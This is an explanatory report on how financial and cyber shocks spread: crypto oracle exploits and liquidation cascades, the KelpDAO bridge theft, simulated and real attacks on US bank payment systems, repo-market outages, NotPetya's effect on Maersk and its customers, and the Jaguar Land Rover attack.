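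The acquittal apparently still stood on 16 November 2026, when another federal judge in New York, Jessica Clarke, relied on it in a case about trading bots. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) describes how two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, placed "lure" transactions for bots that profit by trading just before and after other people's orders. The brothers then used a software flaw to see the bots' private transactions and replace some of them, earning about $25 million. Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud because they had made no false promise. She distinguished their conduct from spoofing, which takes place on regulated markets whose rules forbid it.

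Even so, US law does not permit everything a program's code allows. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Subramanian judged Eisenberg's trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, and that Mango's rules were no defence for those trades.

### Stolen keys and wrong settings

Eisenberg moved a real market price, but other attackers have attacked the oracle or exploited mistakes in how developers set it up. The table lists five cases from 2026.

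| Target | Problem with the price | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ostium | Someone apparently obtained the key that signs the oracle's prices | $18 million to over $23 million |
| Bonzo Finance | Vulnerable oracle from the firm Supra | $9 million |
| Summer Finance | Price manipulation | $6 million |
| Moonwell | Wrong setting priced a coin at $1.12 instead of about $2,200 | $1.8 million |
| Ploutos Money | Oracle applied the bitcoin price to a coin worth one dollar | Almost $400,000 |

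Ostium let people bet on shares, commodities and currencies. According to Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M*, the attacker supplied favourable prices, opened trades and immediately closed them at a profit. The attack took roughly a third of the $63 million or so that Ostium had held. The Bonzo loss came four days earlier. Supra had already repaired the oracle involved on 11 other blockchains, and attackers may have learned what to look for from those repairs.

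At Ploutos, a lending pool, the attacker borrowed 187 ether against eight one-dollar coins. To lend that much, the program must have valued each coin at about $50,000 or more. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* reports that the theft came one block (one batch of blockchain transactions) after the faulty setting took effect. Either the attacker was watching for such errors or, as some observers suspected, an insider was involved. The same article mentions a $10 million hack of YieldBlox, another lending pool.

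The Moonwell error was the accidental result of a code change that a contributor wrote with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. With the coin mispriced at $1.12, almost any loan secured by it would have failed the health test, although the coin had not lost value. The error left Moonwell with $1.8 million of bad debt, meaning loans that the remaining collateral cannot cover. An accidental price error can therefore do as much harm as a deliberate one, and outsiders may be unable to tell which has occurred until someone finds the faulty setting.

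These sums are small even within decentralised finance (DeFi), the part of crypto in which blockchain programs provide financial services. Protos counted over $900 million of DeFi losses in 87 incidents in the first half of 2026. The incidents at Drift Protocol and KelpDAO account for about $577 million, so the other 85 average roughly $4 million each. Stolen keys and attacks on bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, caused over 80% of the losses. Price manipulation therefore caused a small share, although the categories overlap because a thief with an oracle's key can use it to set false prices.

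### When liquidations lower the price

A price that is too low can also trigger forced sales that push it down further. Suppose a coin trades at $100 and every 1,000 coins sold lower its price by $1. Four borrowers have posted the coin as collateral, which the program will sell if the price falls to $96, $94, $90 and $80 respectively. An attacker sells 4,000 coins, which lowers the price to $96 and triggers the first forced sale.

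| Seller | Coins sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 4,000 | $96 |
| First borrower, limit $96 | 3,000 | $93 |
| Second borrower, limit $94 | 4,000 | $89 |
| Third borrower, limit $90 | 2,000 | $87 |

The cascade stops at $87 because the fourth borrower's limit is $80. The attacker's sales lowered the price by $4, and the forced sales lowered it by another $9. The ratio g from the earlier model was 0.75 in the first round of forced sales, 1.33 in the second and 0.5 in the third. If the attacker had sold only 3,000 coins, the price would have stopped at $97 and triggered no forced sales.

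The attacker sold at an average of $98. If buying raises the price as much as selling lowers it, the attacker can buy the 4,000 coins back at an average of $89 and make $36,000 before fees. Without the forced sales, the same trades would only have broken even. Real attackers compete with people who buy as soon as the coin looks cheap. They also rarely know every borrower's limit, although loans on a public blockchain are easier to inspect than loans at a bank.

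### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

The largest single-day wave of crypto liquidations followed a surprise US announcement of tariffs on Chinese imports. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that over $19 billion in leveraged positions were liquidated within 24 hours. That figure is the total size of the positions, not the money traders lost. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position adds $10,000 to the total but may lose only the $1,000.

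Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Every gain on such a contract is another trader's loss. If the price moves so fast that the losers' collateral runs out, the exchange covers the gap from an insurance fund. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) reports that liquidations on 10–11 October exhausted these funds, and that several exchanges simultaneously resorted to auto-deleveraging, the forced closing of profitable positions. The exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way across 75 coins. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that this episode took place mainly within five minutes.

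Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent but can pass risk to cautious traders. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of a coin and has bet $1 million against it, so its gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the firm is exposed to any further fall in the coin's price and may sell its coins too.

Prices specific to one exchange may also have mattered. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls the event a "collateral-depeg cascade", meaning that an asset used as collateral had lost its usual link to another asset's price. An exchange that values collateral only at its own latest price can then liquidate traders who would be safe elsewhere. For example, a trader might owe $800 and have posted 1,000 dollar-backed coins as collateral. If three exchanges quote the coin at $1.00, $1.00 and $0.70, the collateral is worth $1,000 at the median price but only $700 at the third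 exchange's price, which is not enough to cover the debt.

Such an exchange would be a tempting target because moving a price in one place costs less than moving it everywhere. A deliberate attack on 10 October is therefore possible, but this is little evidence that one took place. The tariff announcement is a sufficient trigger, and Hyperliquid's forced closures came as many coins were falling rapidly, which fits a general shock better than an attack on one collateral asset. Someone could still have made the fall worse by selling into it.

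*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven cascades and classes this one as externally triggered, but a large hostile sale would also be an external trigger. The classification is also not a very reliable guide to causes, because the April 2025 cascade also followed tariff news yet had the price pattern of one that arose within the market. The study describes the chain reaction as subcritical, meaning that each forced sale triggered less than one further sale on average. If so, g stayed below 1 even in the record cascade, and a fall of that size needed either a large initial shock or a g only slightly below 1.

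Researchers outside the exchanges cannot easily settle the question. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* relied on daily totals and indirect signs. A manipulator who set off the first few liquidations would be almost impossible to find in a daily total. The study also found that early-warning signals differed from one cascade to another, so an attacker waiting for a fragile moment, as the conditional view suggests, would have trouble recognising one.

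### How far the KelpDAO loss spread

On 18 April 2026 attackers stole about $292 million from a bridge used by KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token representing ether held for its customers. The bridge kept rsETH on the Ethereum blockchain while copies circulated on about 20 others. It released the originals when it received a message that someone had returned copies on another blockchain. Only one verifier, run by the company LayerZero, checked these messages.

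Galaxy Research (2026) explains that the attackers corrupted two of the servers that supplied the verifier's data and overloaded the others with traffic, so that the verifier switched to the corrupted ones. Those servers sent false data to the verifier and correct data to everyone else, which hid the attack from LayerZero's monitoring. Comparing several sources helps defend against altered prices, but it fails if an attacker can disable the uncorrupted sources. KelpDAO and LayerZero blamed each other for the weak setup. The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026) reports KelpDAO's claim that a single verifier was LayerZero's default.

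Selling the stolen tokens would have crashed their price, so the attackers then posted most of them as collateral, mainly at the lending program Aave, and borrowed about $236 million. Aave froze the affected markets 77 minutes after the theft, too late to stop these loans.

Within 48 hours, deposits across DeFi fell by $13.2 billion, from $99.5 billion to $86.3 billion. The drop was about 45 times the amount stolen, and most of it came from withdrawals and falling asset values. Aave's deposits fell by almost a third. Borrowers had taken everything in some of its pools, so the remaining depositors could not withdraw. These limits affected about $5.1 billion in dollar-backed coins. As in a bank run, the people who withdrew first got all their money. Customers also withdrew funds from lending programs that held no rsETH.

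Loan limits greatly affected the damage. Aave lent up to 93% of the value of a borrower's collateral, while SparkLend, a competitor, lent up to 72%. If KelpDAO had spread the loss over every rsETH token, each would have lost about 15% of its value. Collateral worth $100 would have dropped to $85, leaving a $93 loan about $8 short but a $72 loan fully covered. Morpho, another lending program, had only $1 million of exposure because it keeps its markets in separate pools.

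LlamaRisk, Aave's risk manager, estimated the program's bad debt at $124 million or $230 million, depending on how KelpDAO shared out the loss. Galaxy Research reported these estimates and also found 17 large loans, totalling $818 million, within 5% of their liquidation thresholds. A cut in the recorded value of rsETH could have liquidated all of them together. These figures date from two days after the theft, when nobody had agreed who would pay. The episode supports the cascade view up to a point, since one forged message caused withdrawals at unrelated programs within two days, but the spread described here stayed within crypto.

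### What freezing the money achieved

Pausing the bridge after 46 minutes blocked two more theft attempts. On 21 April, nine of the 12 members of a council that can override the Arbitrum blockchain voted to seize 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million. They temporarily changed the bridge's software and moved the ether with a forged message in the attacker's name. This recovered about 29% of the ether the attacker held, but the attacker immediately started moving the rest.

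Legal claims delayed the return of the seized ether to the victims. People with old court judgments against North Korea claimed the ether because investigators had tentatively linked the theft to North Korean hackers. A court order on 1 May blocked the transfer, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. The court later allowed the ether to move to Aave, but The Defiant reported that the court had not yet decided who could ultimately claim it.

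Outside money helped more. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that a relief fund called DeFi United had secured over $300 million by 30 April. That was more than even the higher estimate of Aave's bad debt. Many contributors were companies and programs with a clear interest in restoring confidence, including Aave's own governing organisation and LayerZero. They acted roughly as a central bank or a group of large banks might in a banking crisis, but they had no obligation to help.

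Companies froze stolen funds on a larger scale after thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports that the attacker apparently ordered withdrawals through an engineer's compromised laptop, without tampering with an oracle. Binance said its partners had frozen roughly $3 billion. Tether and Circle, which issue dollar-backed coins, froze nearly $1.57 billion and over $800 million of this, according to The Paypers' *Binance hit by USD 6.3 bln hack tied to North Korea*.

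Crypto markets have more central intermediaries than the word "decentralised" suggests. Prosecutors made the same point about Mango, whose operators could pause the program and did so after Eisenberg's withdrawals. But these programs pay out automatically, while the people who can intervene need minutes or days to agree. An attacker can therefore withdraw funds before anyone intervenes, and the victims then depend on whatever emergency powers someone has kept.

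### Why banks have seldom been affected

The Binance theft is the largest in crypto's history, but it had a modest effect on prices. The Block's *Binance* reports that bitcoin fell 3.5% over four hours. The value of orders close to the market price in Binance's main bitcoin contract fell from $113 million to $71 million and recovered fully by 2 November. The article is noticeably favourable to Binance, but The Paypers also reported a fall in bitcoin of just over 3%. About $1.5 billion of leveraged positions were liquidated, less than a tenth of the total after the tariff announcement a year earlier.

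One reason is that Binance could cover the theft, about 4.4% of its assets, with company funds and no outside loan. In the first nine and a half hours after withdrawals reopened on 1 November, customers took out $3.65 billion more than they deposited, which Binance could also meet. A smaller exchange that lost half its assets would have had to leave customers unpaid.

Banks also play little part in the loans described here. Depositors in a lending program supply crypto, borrowers post other crypto as collateral, and the depositors bear the loss if the collateral no longer covers the loans. They may be ruined, but they don't owe a bank money unless they borrowed from one to invest. The losses are also small by the banking system's standards. All the hacks, scams and frauds that the analytics firm Crystal Intelligence counted between 2011 and March 2025 total about $22.7 billion, less than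 1% of what Fedwire carried on an average day in 2020.

The attackers' motives have probably helped limit the damage as well. Investigators linked both the KelpDAO and Binance thefts to North Korean hackers, who took money they could hope to spend. A state that wanted to cause panic might choose a different target, such as the issuer of a widely used dollar-backed coin. If holders all demanded their dollars at once, the issuer would have to draw on its bank deposits or sell other reserves, which could spread the trouble beyond crypto. Losses can also spread through shares. After the Binance theft, shares in Coinbase, a crypto exchange, fell 4.8%, and those in Strategy, another listed company, fell nearly 6%. Falls of that size would reduce the collateral held by a bank that had lent heavily against such shares, but would leave most secured loans covered.

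## Whether an attack on one bank or supplier spreads through the financial system

Losses in crypto have seldom reached banks, but an attacker could target the system banks use to pay each other. Banks fund much of what they send with money they have just received. A bank that can receive payments but not send them therefore drains money from the others, even if nobody steals anything.

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) gives an example. A bank has $50 in reserves, the deposits at the Federal Reserve that banks use to pay each other. It expects $100 from each of two other banks and owes $200 to a third. If an attack stops one of the $100 payments, the bank has only $150. It must find another $50 or pay late, which passes the shortage on to the bank it owes.

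Fedwire, the US system for large payments, completes a payment as soon as it receives the sender's request, even if the receiving bank's own computers are down. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, call a bank in this position a "liquidity black hole" because it absorbs money that it can't pass on. Something similar happened after the 11 September 2001 attacks damaged the property and communications of many banks in lower Manhattan. The money still exists, so a central bank loan can fill the gap until the attacked bank can pay again, an assurance that depositors in the crypto thefts described earlier didn't have.

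### A simulated attack on one of the largest banks

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee call their study a "pre-mortem" because it examines a crippling attack before one has happened. They used records of Fedwire payments from 2018, when banks sent about $2.85 trillion on an average day. They removed the payments of each of the five most active banks in turn and counted any other bank as impaired if this left it with unusually low reserves. They later used the same method in *When It Rains, It Pours*.

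On average, the attack impaired only 6% of institutions, but these held about 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the published version of the study, puts the average at 31% of the network. The share of assets is much higher than the share of institutions because the largest banks send each other so much money that one can easily impair another.

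By the fifth day of a longer attack, an average of 37% of institutions would have had a negative balance, which is a clearer sign of trouble than low reserves. This assumes that they kept paying as usual and that the Federal Reserve did nothing, which is unlikely over five days.

The researchers also tested what would happen if other banks hoarded cash. A bank stopped paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its incoming payments by more than they ever had in 2018. Hoarding protects the bank that does it but deprives others of money, so its overall effect is hard to predict. In the test, it made the average share of impaired banks only about 1% larger.

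Hoarding had a greater effect on the payments themselves. The total that banks failed to send, including the attacked bank's own payments, could reach more than 2.5 times US GDP for one day, but Fedwire normally carries roughly 30 times daily GDP. The hoarding banks held back about 0.75 times daily GDP on average, or around 2% of normal payments. An average top-five bank sends nearly 10% of them, so hoarding added perhaps a fifth to the original loss. In the model from the first section, this corresponds to a g of a little under 0.2.

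That estimate depends heavily on when banks start hoarding money. The simulated banks reacted only when their own money was missing, but real banks might stop paying as soon as they heard a rumour. Eisenbach and colleagues expect a larger cascade if the attacker publicises the attack.

An attacker could do more damage by choosing the right day. The effect was about 11% larger than average on predictably busy days, and about 25% larger on days when the target had a lot to pay. The worst day for each bank, identified with hindsight, was 63% worse than average. To choose that day in advance, an attacker would need to know what many other banks were about to pay. According to the blog Money and Banking, researchers often need data on individual institutions or transactions to assess such networks, and these data are normally not public. The lack of public data also makes an attack harder to plan.

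Attackers might also prefer smaller banks, which can spend less on security. The researchers looked for groups of US banks with under $10 billion in assets that could impair one of the top five if they all stopped sending payments. They found such a group on only 23 of 250 days, and it contained 24 banks on average. When they included US branches of foreign banks, which often have few assets but send large payments, the number of days rose to 180. On at least half of those days, one or two institutions were enough. But the large bank was sometimes already close to the impairment threshold, and the researchers knew the day's payments when they chose the group.

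### A real attack on a supplier to banks

Kotidis and Schreft studied a real attack on a technology company that connected more than 50 banks and other institutions to Fedwire. The company discovered an intrusion and took its systems offline. Its clients could still receive payments but had to find another way to send them. The attack lasted several days, but Kotidis and Schreft do not disclose its exact length, its dates or the company's name, which are confidential.

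The clients switched to slower methods, such as entering payments on a website or phoning the Federal Reserve, which usually accepts three payments per call. Staff needed authorisation in advance and had to prove their identity. Normally 93% of the clients sent at least one payment by the end of the day, but only 74% did so on the first day of the attack.

| Drop in payments relative to other banks | First day | Middle days | Last day |
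|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments, all clients | 33% | 13% | 11% |
| Value, all clients | 46% | 20% | 18% |
| Value, clients still without the supplier's service | 46% | 21% | 46% |

The clients normally sent only 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, so a 46% drop in their payments disrupted about 0.32% of the total. Without backup methods, the full 0.7% would have been disrupted. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) also conclude in the published version, *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, that the banks' and the supplier's contingency plans reduced the effect by more than half.

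This may be too favourable. The value of the clients' payments was 72% lower than on the same day a week earlier, and comparisons with two weeks, a month and a year earlier gave similar results. The 46% figure comes from a statistical model that uses logarithms of the payments between pairs of banks. It may therefore leave out pairs whose payments stopped completely, because zero has no logarithm. If 72% is closer to the truth, the backup methods preserved little more than a quarter of the clients' normal payments, but the attack still disrupted only about 0.5% of all payments in the system.

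Payments had already recovered to about 80% of normal during the middle days, when almost no client had the supplier back. The clients still waiting on the last day may have been the ones that coped worst, so the last row of the table doesn't necessarily show that the manual methods had stopped working by then. If they were, Kotidis and Schreft give the supplier's repairs too much credit for the improvement.

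The damage spread to banks that had never used the supplier. About 60% of the banks receiving payments were exposed because they normally received money from the supplier's clients, which made up 15% of their incoming payments on average. A bank with that average exposure would have received roughly a tenth less than usual on the first day. Some small banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, some larger ones from the interbank market, and the very largest drew on their reserves. The extra borrowing was modest. Average exposure raised a small bank's chance of taking a Federal Reserve loan on the first day by less than half a percentage point, even among those with no other recent borrowing.

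It is less clear whether these banks passed the shortage on. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that a 1% drop in a bank's incoming payments was associated with a 0.33% drop in its outgoing payments. If the same happened at every step, g would be 0.33 and the total loss would be about 1.5 times the original loss. The drop in outgoing payments was not quite statistically significant, so the true g may have been close to zero. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open late, which gave the affected banks time to catch up.

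The pre-mortem also simulates an attack on a supplier to several large and medium-sized banks. The result was much worse than in the real attack, with banks holding an average of 60% of assets becoming impaired. That figure isn't directly comparable with a share of disrupted payments, but two differences between the simulation and the real attack clearly matter. The simulated clients sent no payments all day, while many of the real ones found another way to send theirs. The real clients also didn't include the largest US banks, any one of which may send more than ten times as much as all of the supplier's clients combined. The real attack is therefore good evidence that a small shock to payments can die out, but weak evidence about an attack that stops one of the largest banks.

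### When depositors run from healthy banks

Fear can also spread the disruption to banks that have missed no payments. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) considers what would happen if companies and investment funds heard of a serious attack on one bank and withdrew their deposits from others as a precaution. Depositors might do this even if they believed their own bank was solvent, because they could worry about losing access to money they need for payments that day. Each would also have more reason to hurry if others were likely to withdraw first.

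Eisenbach and colleagues point out that an attack may weaken the usual reason for a run, because a bank whose systems are down can't pay anyone, however early they ask. But customers could still withdraw money from the parts of the bank that work, or from other banks.

Duffie and Younger examined 12 of the largest US financial institutions, using data from the third quarter of 2018. They treated over $2.8 trillion of institutional deposits as at risk, but the 12 institutions held cash and assets they could easily sell equal to about 78% of their wholesale funding, which comes from large institutions rather than ordinary savers.

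| Type of asset | Share of wholesale funding covered | When a bank could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves at the Federal Reserve | 25% | The same day |
| US government debt and government-backed mortgage securities | 37% | Mostly the next day |
| Other liquid assets, mainly mortgage securities | 15% | Within about a week |

They then compared three 30-day runs. The first takes about 24% of wholesale deposits, as US liquidity rules assume, while an "adverse" cyber run takes 50% and a "severe" one 75%. The average institution could barely cover the severe run from its own assets. Custody banks, which hold securities for investors, had liquid assets worth only about 50% of their wholesale funding, so they would probably need Federal Reserve loans in a severe run.

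The speed of withdrawals may matter as much as the total. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, institutional investors at one point withdrew more than 10% a day from some money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are an alternative to bank deposits. If depositors withdrew 10% of the original wholesale funding each day, reserves alone would last two and a half days. By then a bank could have sold some of its government debt, though perhaps at a low price if many banks were selling at once.

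Duffie and Younger conclude that the 12 institutions could survive a fairly extreme run. They are less confident about the payment system, because customers might refuse to send money through banks they suspected were under attack. They acknowledge that they guessed the sizes of the runs, and nobody has observed a cyber run on a large US bank.

A smaller case from Bulgaria shows that the mechanism is possible. In June 2014, customers rushed to withdraw money from FIB, the country's largest domestic bank, after phishing emails claimed that it was short of cash. The senders did not need to break into FIB's computers. Depositors were already nervous because the authorities were dealing with another failing bank, so the case fits the conditional view well.

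### Outages in short-term lending markets

Banks and investment firms also borrow from each other through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which the borrower sells securities and promises to buy them back at a set price on a set date. The US repo market has over $10 trillion outstanding on a typical day. *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding* (Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik, 2026) simulates attacks that disable individual lenders in one part of this market. It is a working paper from a US Treasury research office, not an official assessment of the risk.

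The average outage at a lender affected seven borrowers. The worst affected more than 20 and disrupted over $100 billion of lending. Losing a large lender could raise interest rates across the market by more than half a percentage point. Borrowers deal with the same few lenders every day, so they can't easily replace one that suddenly stops lending. Cybersecurity ratings suggested that banks were more vulnerable to attack, but outages at asset managers, mainly money market funds, did more damage because they lend the most.

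A rise of half a point would be serious, but repo rates have risen by more than that before. On 17 September 2019, without any cyberattack, they jumped from about 2% to an average of over 3%, and some borrowers paid close to 10%. The Federal Reserve intervened immediately. An attack on one large lender might therefore resemble a disruption that the system has already survived, unless it came when the repo market was already under similar strain.

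The time of day also mattered. Outages at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. caused the most immediate disruption because many trades settle then. But if the lender recovered slowly, an outage that began between 7 and 8 a.m. could do even more harm because it would last into the busy period.

### What past attacks did to other institutions

In 2016, thieves stole money from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, by sending false payment instructions rather than causing an outage. They sent the instructions through SWIFT, a network that banks use for payment messages, and took the money from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Duffie and Younger put the theft at $81 million, while Eisenbach and colleagues mention transfers of over $100 million. The figures could both be right if some of the transferred money never reached the thieves or was later recovered.

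Either sum is less than 0.01% of what Fedwire carried on an average day in 2018. Neither study reports that the theft disrupted payments between other banks. The attackers took a large sum from one institution but did not stop a major bank from making payments, so the theft did not test contagion.

Attacks on suppliers match the models more closely. In January 2023, an attack on ION Trading UK forced several European and US banks and brokers to process trades by hand. One of them, StoneX, could not carry out its usual checks on payments and transfer requests, which delayed its trading and clearing services. Kotidis and Schreft cite a Bloomberg report of 1 February that US authorities saw no "systemic financial risk". That was an early judgement, but in 2025 Eisenbach and colleagues still knew of no systemic cyber event.

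An earlier attack came at a much worse time, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic. On 20 March 2020, an apparent ransomware attack hit Finastra, which provides payment services to banks. Finastra disconnected its servers, and some customers lost access to payments. Eisenbach and colleagues mention no wider disruption. This counts slightly against the conditional view, but the Federal Reserve was already supplying banks with a lot of extra cash. It is also unclear how much money Finastra's customers normally sent, so the attack may have been too small to test that view.

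Staff at ION's clients and at the banks in Kotidis and Schreft's study kept at least some business going by working manually. But staff can make payments by hand only if they know who is owed what. An attacker who secretly altered a large bank's records could leave the bank unable to pay even after its computers were running again, because staff would first have to work out which balances were correct.

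Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that if the payments missed during their simulated one-day attack were never made, the worst-affected 5% of impaired banks would face losses equal to at least 37% of their tier-1 capital, the main cushion that protects a bank from insolvency. A Federal Reserve loan would help such a bank make payments but would not restore its capital. Sheltered Harbor, an industry programme that keeps backup data, covered about 70% of US deposit accounts in 2019. These backups should help restore customers' balances, but a bank would still have to work out which recent payments were genuine.

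## How attacks on logistics systems spread through trade

A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of money, but no equivalent lender can supply a car factory whose gearboxes are stuck on a ship. Delayed goods also take up space on quays and lorries, so a stoppage in one place quickly delays unrelated deliveries.

### Why delays outlast the attack

Many factories and shops keep low stocks because storage costs money. If a factory has enough of a part for three days, it can keep producing through a two-day interruption in deliveries, but a ten-day interruption stops production for seven days. One missing part can stop the whole assembly line, even if every other supplier delivers on time.

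Moving goods also requires data. Terminal operators have to know which ship each container should board, and customs officers need a declaration before they release the container. A terminal that loses these records may be unable to process containers even if its cranes still work. Rerouting goods is often slow or impossible, because nearby ports and rival shipping lines have limited room and a container already at sea can't change ships.

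When the computers return, the terminal must clear its backlog as well as its normal work. Suppose D containers arrive each day, the terminal can handle at most C, and an attack stops a share s of its work for T days. The time needed to clear the backlog is

s × D × T / (C − D)

If a terminal receives 1,000 containers a day and can process 1,200, it needs 50 days to clear the backlog after a complete ten-day stop. If staff can process 80% of arrivals by hand during those ten days, it needs only ten days to catch up. But if 1,100 containers arrive each day, recovery from a complete stop takes 110 days. The same attack therefore does far more damage in a busy season, as expected under the conditional view. Real delays should be shorter, because some customers will send their goods elsewhere.

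### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software intended to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) calls it the most damaging cyberattack in history up to that time. The attackers had planted a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for tax reporting. Foreign companies with a Ukrainian subsidiary often had the program too. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026), a study of seven incidents, describes the general pattern, in which attackers exploit a company's trust in its suppliers to get around its defences.

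NotPetya then spread without human help. It combined EternalBlue, a tool that hackers had leaked from the US National Security Agency in April, with Mimikatz, which finds administrators' passwords in a computer's memory. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue used, but NotPetya could infect one unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to enter patched ones. The malware displayed a ransom demand, although its makers had not designed it to keep track of the keys needed to unlock the data.

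The Danish company Maersk, the world's largest container shipper, could not take new orders the next day. Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported congestion at some of the 76 port terminals that Maersk's subsidiary APM Terminals ran. Some of the stoppage was deliberate. iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017) reports that Maersk shut down systems in three of its businesses to contain the malware, because they exchanged data with each other and with partners around the world.

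The attack affected 17 terminals, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, and shut down or severely slowed operations in places as far apart as Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Nhava Sheva in India. Some terminals had to find extra storage for export containers because APM could not access the booking data. In New York and New Jersey, computers, phones and the gate system failed, and staff turned to paper. Others improvised with WhatsApp and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

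Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and recovery took until 9 July. Its volume dropped by only 20%, because staff handled the rest manually. Over ten days, the lost volume equals two days of normal business, although the worst-hit terminals must have lost much more. *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) reports Maersk's later estimate that the attack cost $250–300 million, less than 4% of the group's revenue in the following quarter. FedEx took longer to recover, and its European subsidiary TNT Express was still doing some work by hand six weeks after the attack.

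NotPetya crossed borders within hours, which is consistent with the cascade view, but it also fits Maschmeyer's trilemma. Its makers got speed and intensity by giving up control, and the malware hit companies far outside Ukraine.

### What NotPetya cost the victims' customers

Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly and for which they had supply-chain data. The companies reported combined costs of $1.8 billion, ranging from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck. The researchers then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies.

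They compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industry and country. One of their examples is a pair of US makers of medical equipment, one of which ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine. If both usually earn similar profits and only the Maersk customer's profits fall after June 2017, the attack is a likely reason. In simplified form, the equation is

profit / assets = β × (after the attack × linked to a victim) + company effect + peer-group effect + error

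The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the peer-group effect removes changes shared by all similar companies in the same year. The coefficient β is the remaining change for companies linked to a victim. The estimates use annual accounts from 2014 to 2018, and profits at linked and unlinked companies had followed similar trends before the attack.

For customers, the estimated effect (β) was a fall in profits relative to assets of 1.3 percentage points, a quarter of the typical company's level. The standard error implies a range of about 0.1 to 2.5 points, so the evidence that profits fell is stronger than the evidence for how much. Having other suppliers greatly reduced the loss. Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points on average, while those with five or more had no measurable loss.

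The researchers found no effect on the customers' own customers. They also found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers, but that result is less reassuring because the range around the estimated fall of 0.5 points includes both zero and a fall of more than 1 point.

Crosignani and colleagues estimated the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion, four times the victims' own costs. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the published version, repeats the fourfold figure. In the model from the first section, g would be about 4 in the first round, which covers direct customers, and close to zero in the second. A high g in one round therefore does not necessarily start a runaway cascade.

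The multiplier of four is much less certain than it sounds. The researchers say they combined β with the number, size and profitability of the affected customers. Their published averages imply about 215 customers with roughly $560 billion in yearly profits, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. But β is a percentage of assets, not profits. These customers had about $9.1 trillion in assets, so the same percentage would give a loss of nearly $120 billion a year. That is hard to believe when the victims themselves lost $1.8 billion, and the average effect probably does not apply to the largest customers. The researchers call $7.3 billion conservative, but they appear to have calculated it by applying β to profits instead of assets.

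The comparison also can't measure the total loss to the economy. If Evergreen's customers won orders that Maersk's customers could not fill, the gap between the two groups includes those gains as well as the losses.

Bank credit kept the customers' losses from causing further damage. In confidential US loan records, affected customers drew 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points more of their agreed credit lines than similar companies did. Banks considered these customers riskier and charged them higher interest, but the customers repaid on time as often as other borrowers. They also did not cut jobs or investment relative to their peers.

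This happened during an economic expansion with stable financial conditions. In a banking crisis, the same customers might have been unable to borrow and could have passed the shock on by delaying payments or laying off staff. The study therefore does not cover an attack on trade when credit is scarce, which is the case that matters most for the conditional view.

The customers also reduced their dependence on the suppliers that NotPetya had hit. Within six months they had formed 13–15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable companies had, and in 2018 they became more likely to drop the affected suppliers. A second attack on the same suppliers might therefore have spread less.

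### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

In *Pirates without Borders*, a discussion of the NotPetya study, Gofman (2020) distinguishes three ways an attack can spread between businesses. Malware can move from one company's computers to another's, a company forced to stop work can trade less with its partners, and that company can leave them short of cash. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) did widespread damage through lost orders and cash shortages, without infecting the company's suppliers.

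JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025) says that the company shut down its own systems to limit the attack. UK production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which rates cyber incidents in Britain, estimated that the UK lost £1.9 billion in total (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and that the attack affected over 5,000 UK organisations. Most of the loss was manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers. The insurance industry funds the Centre, as James Pearson of Reuters noted, and insurers have an interest in companies taking such losses seriously.

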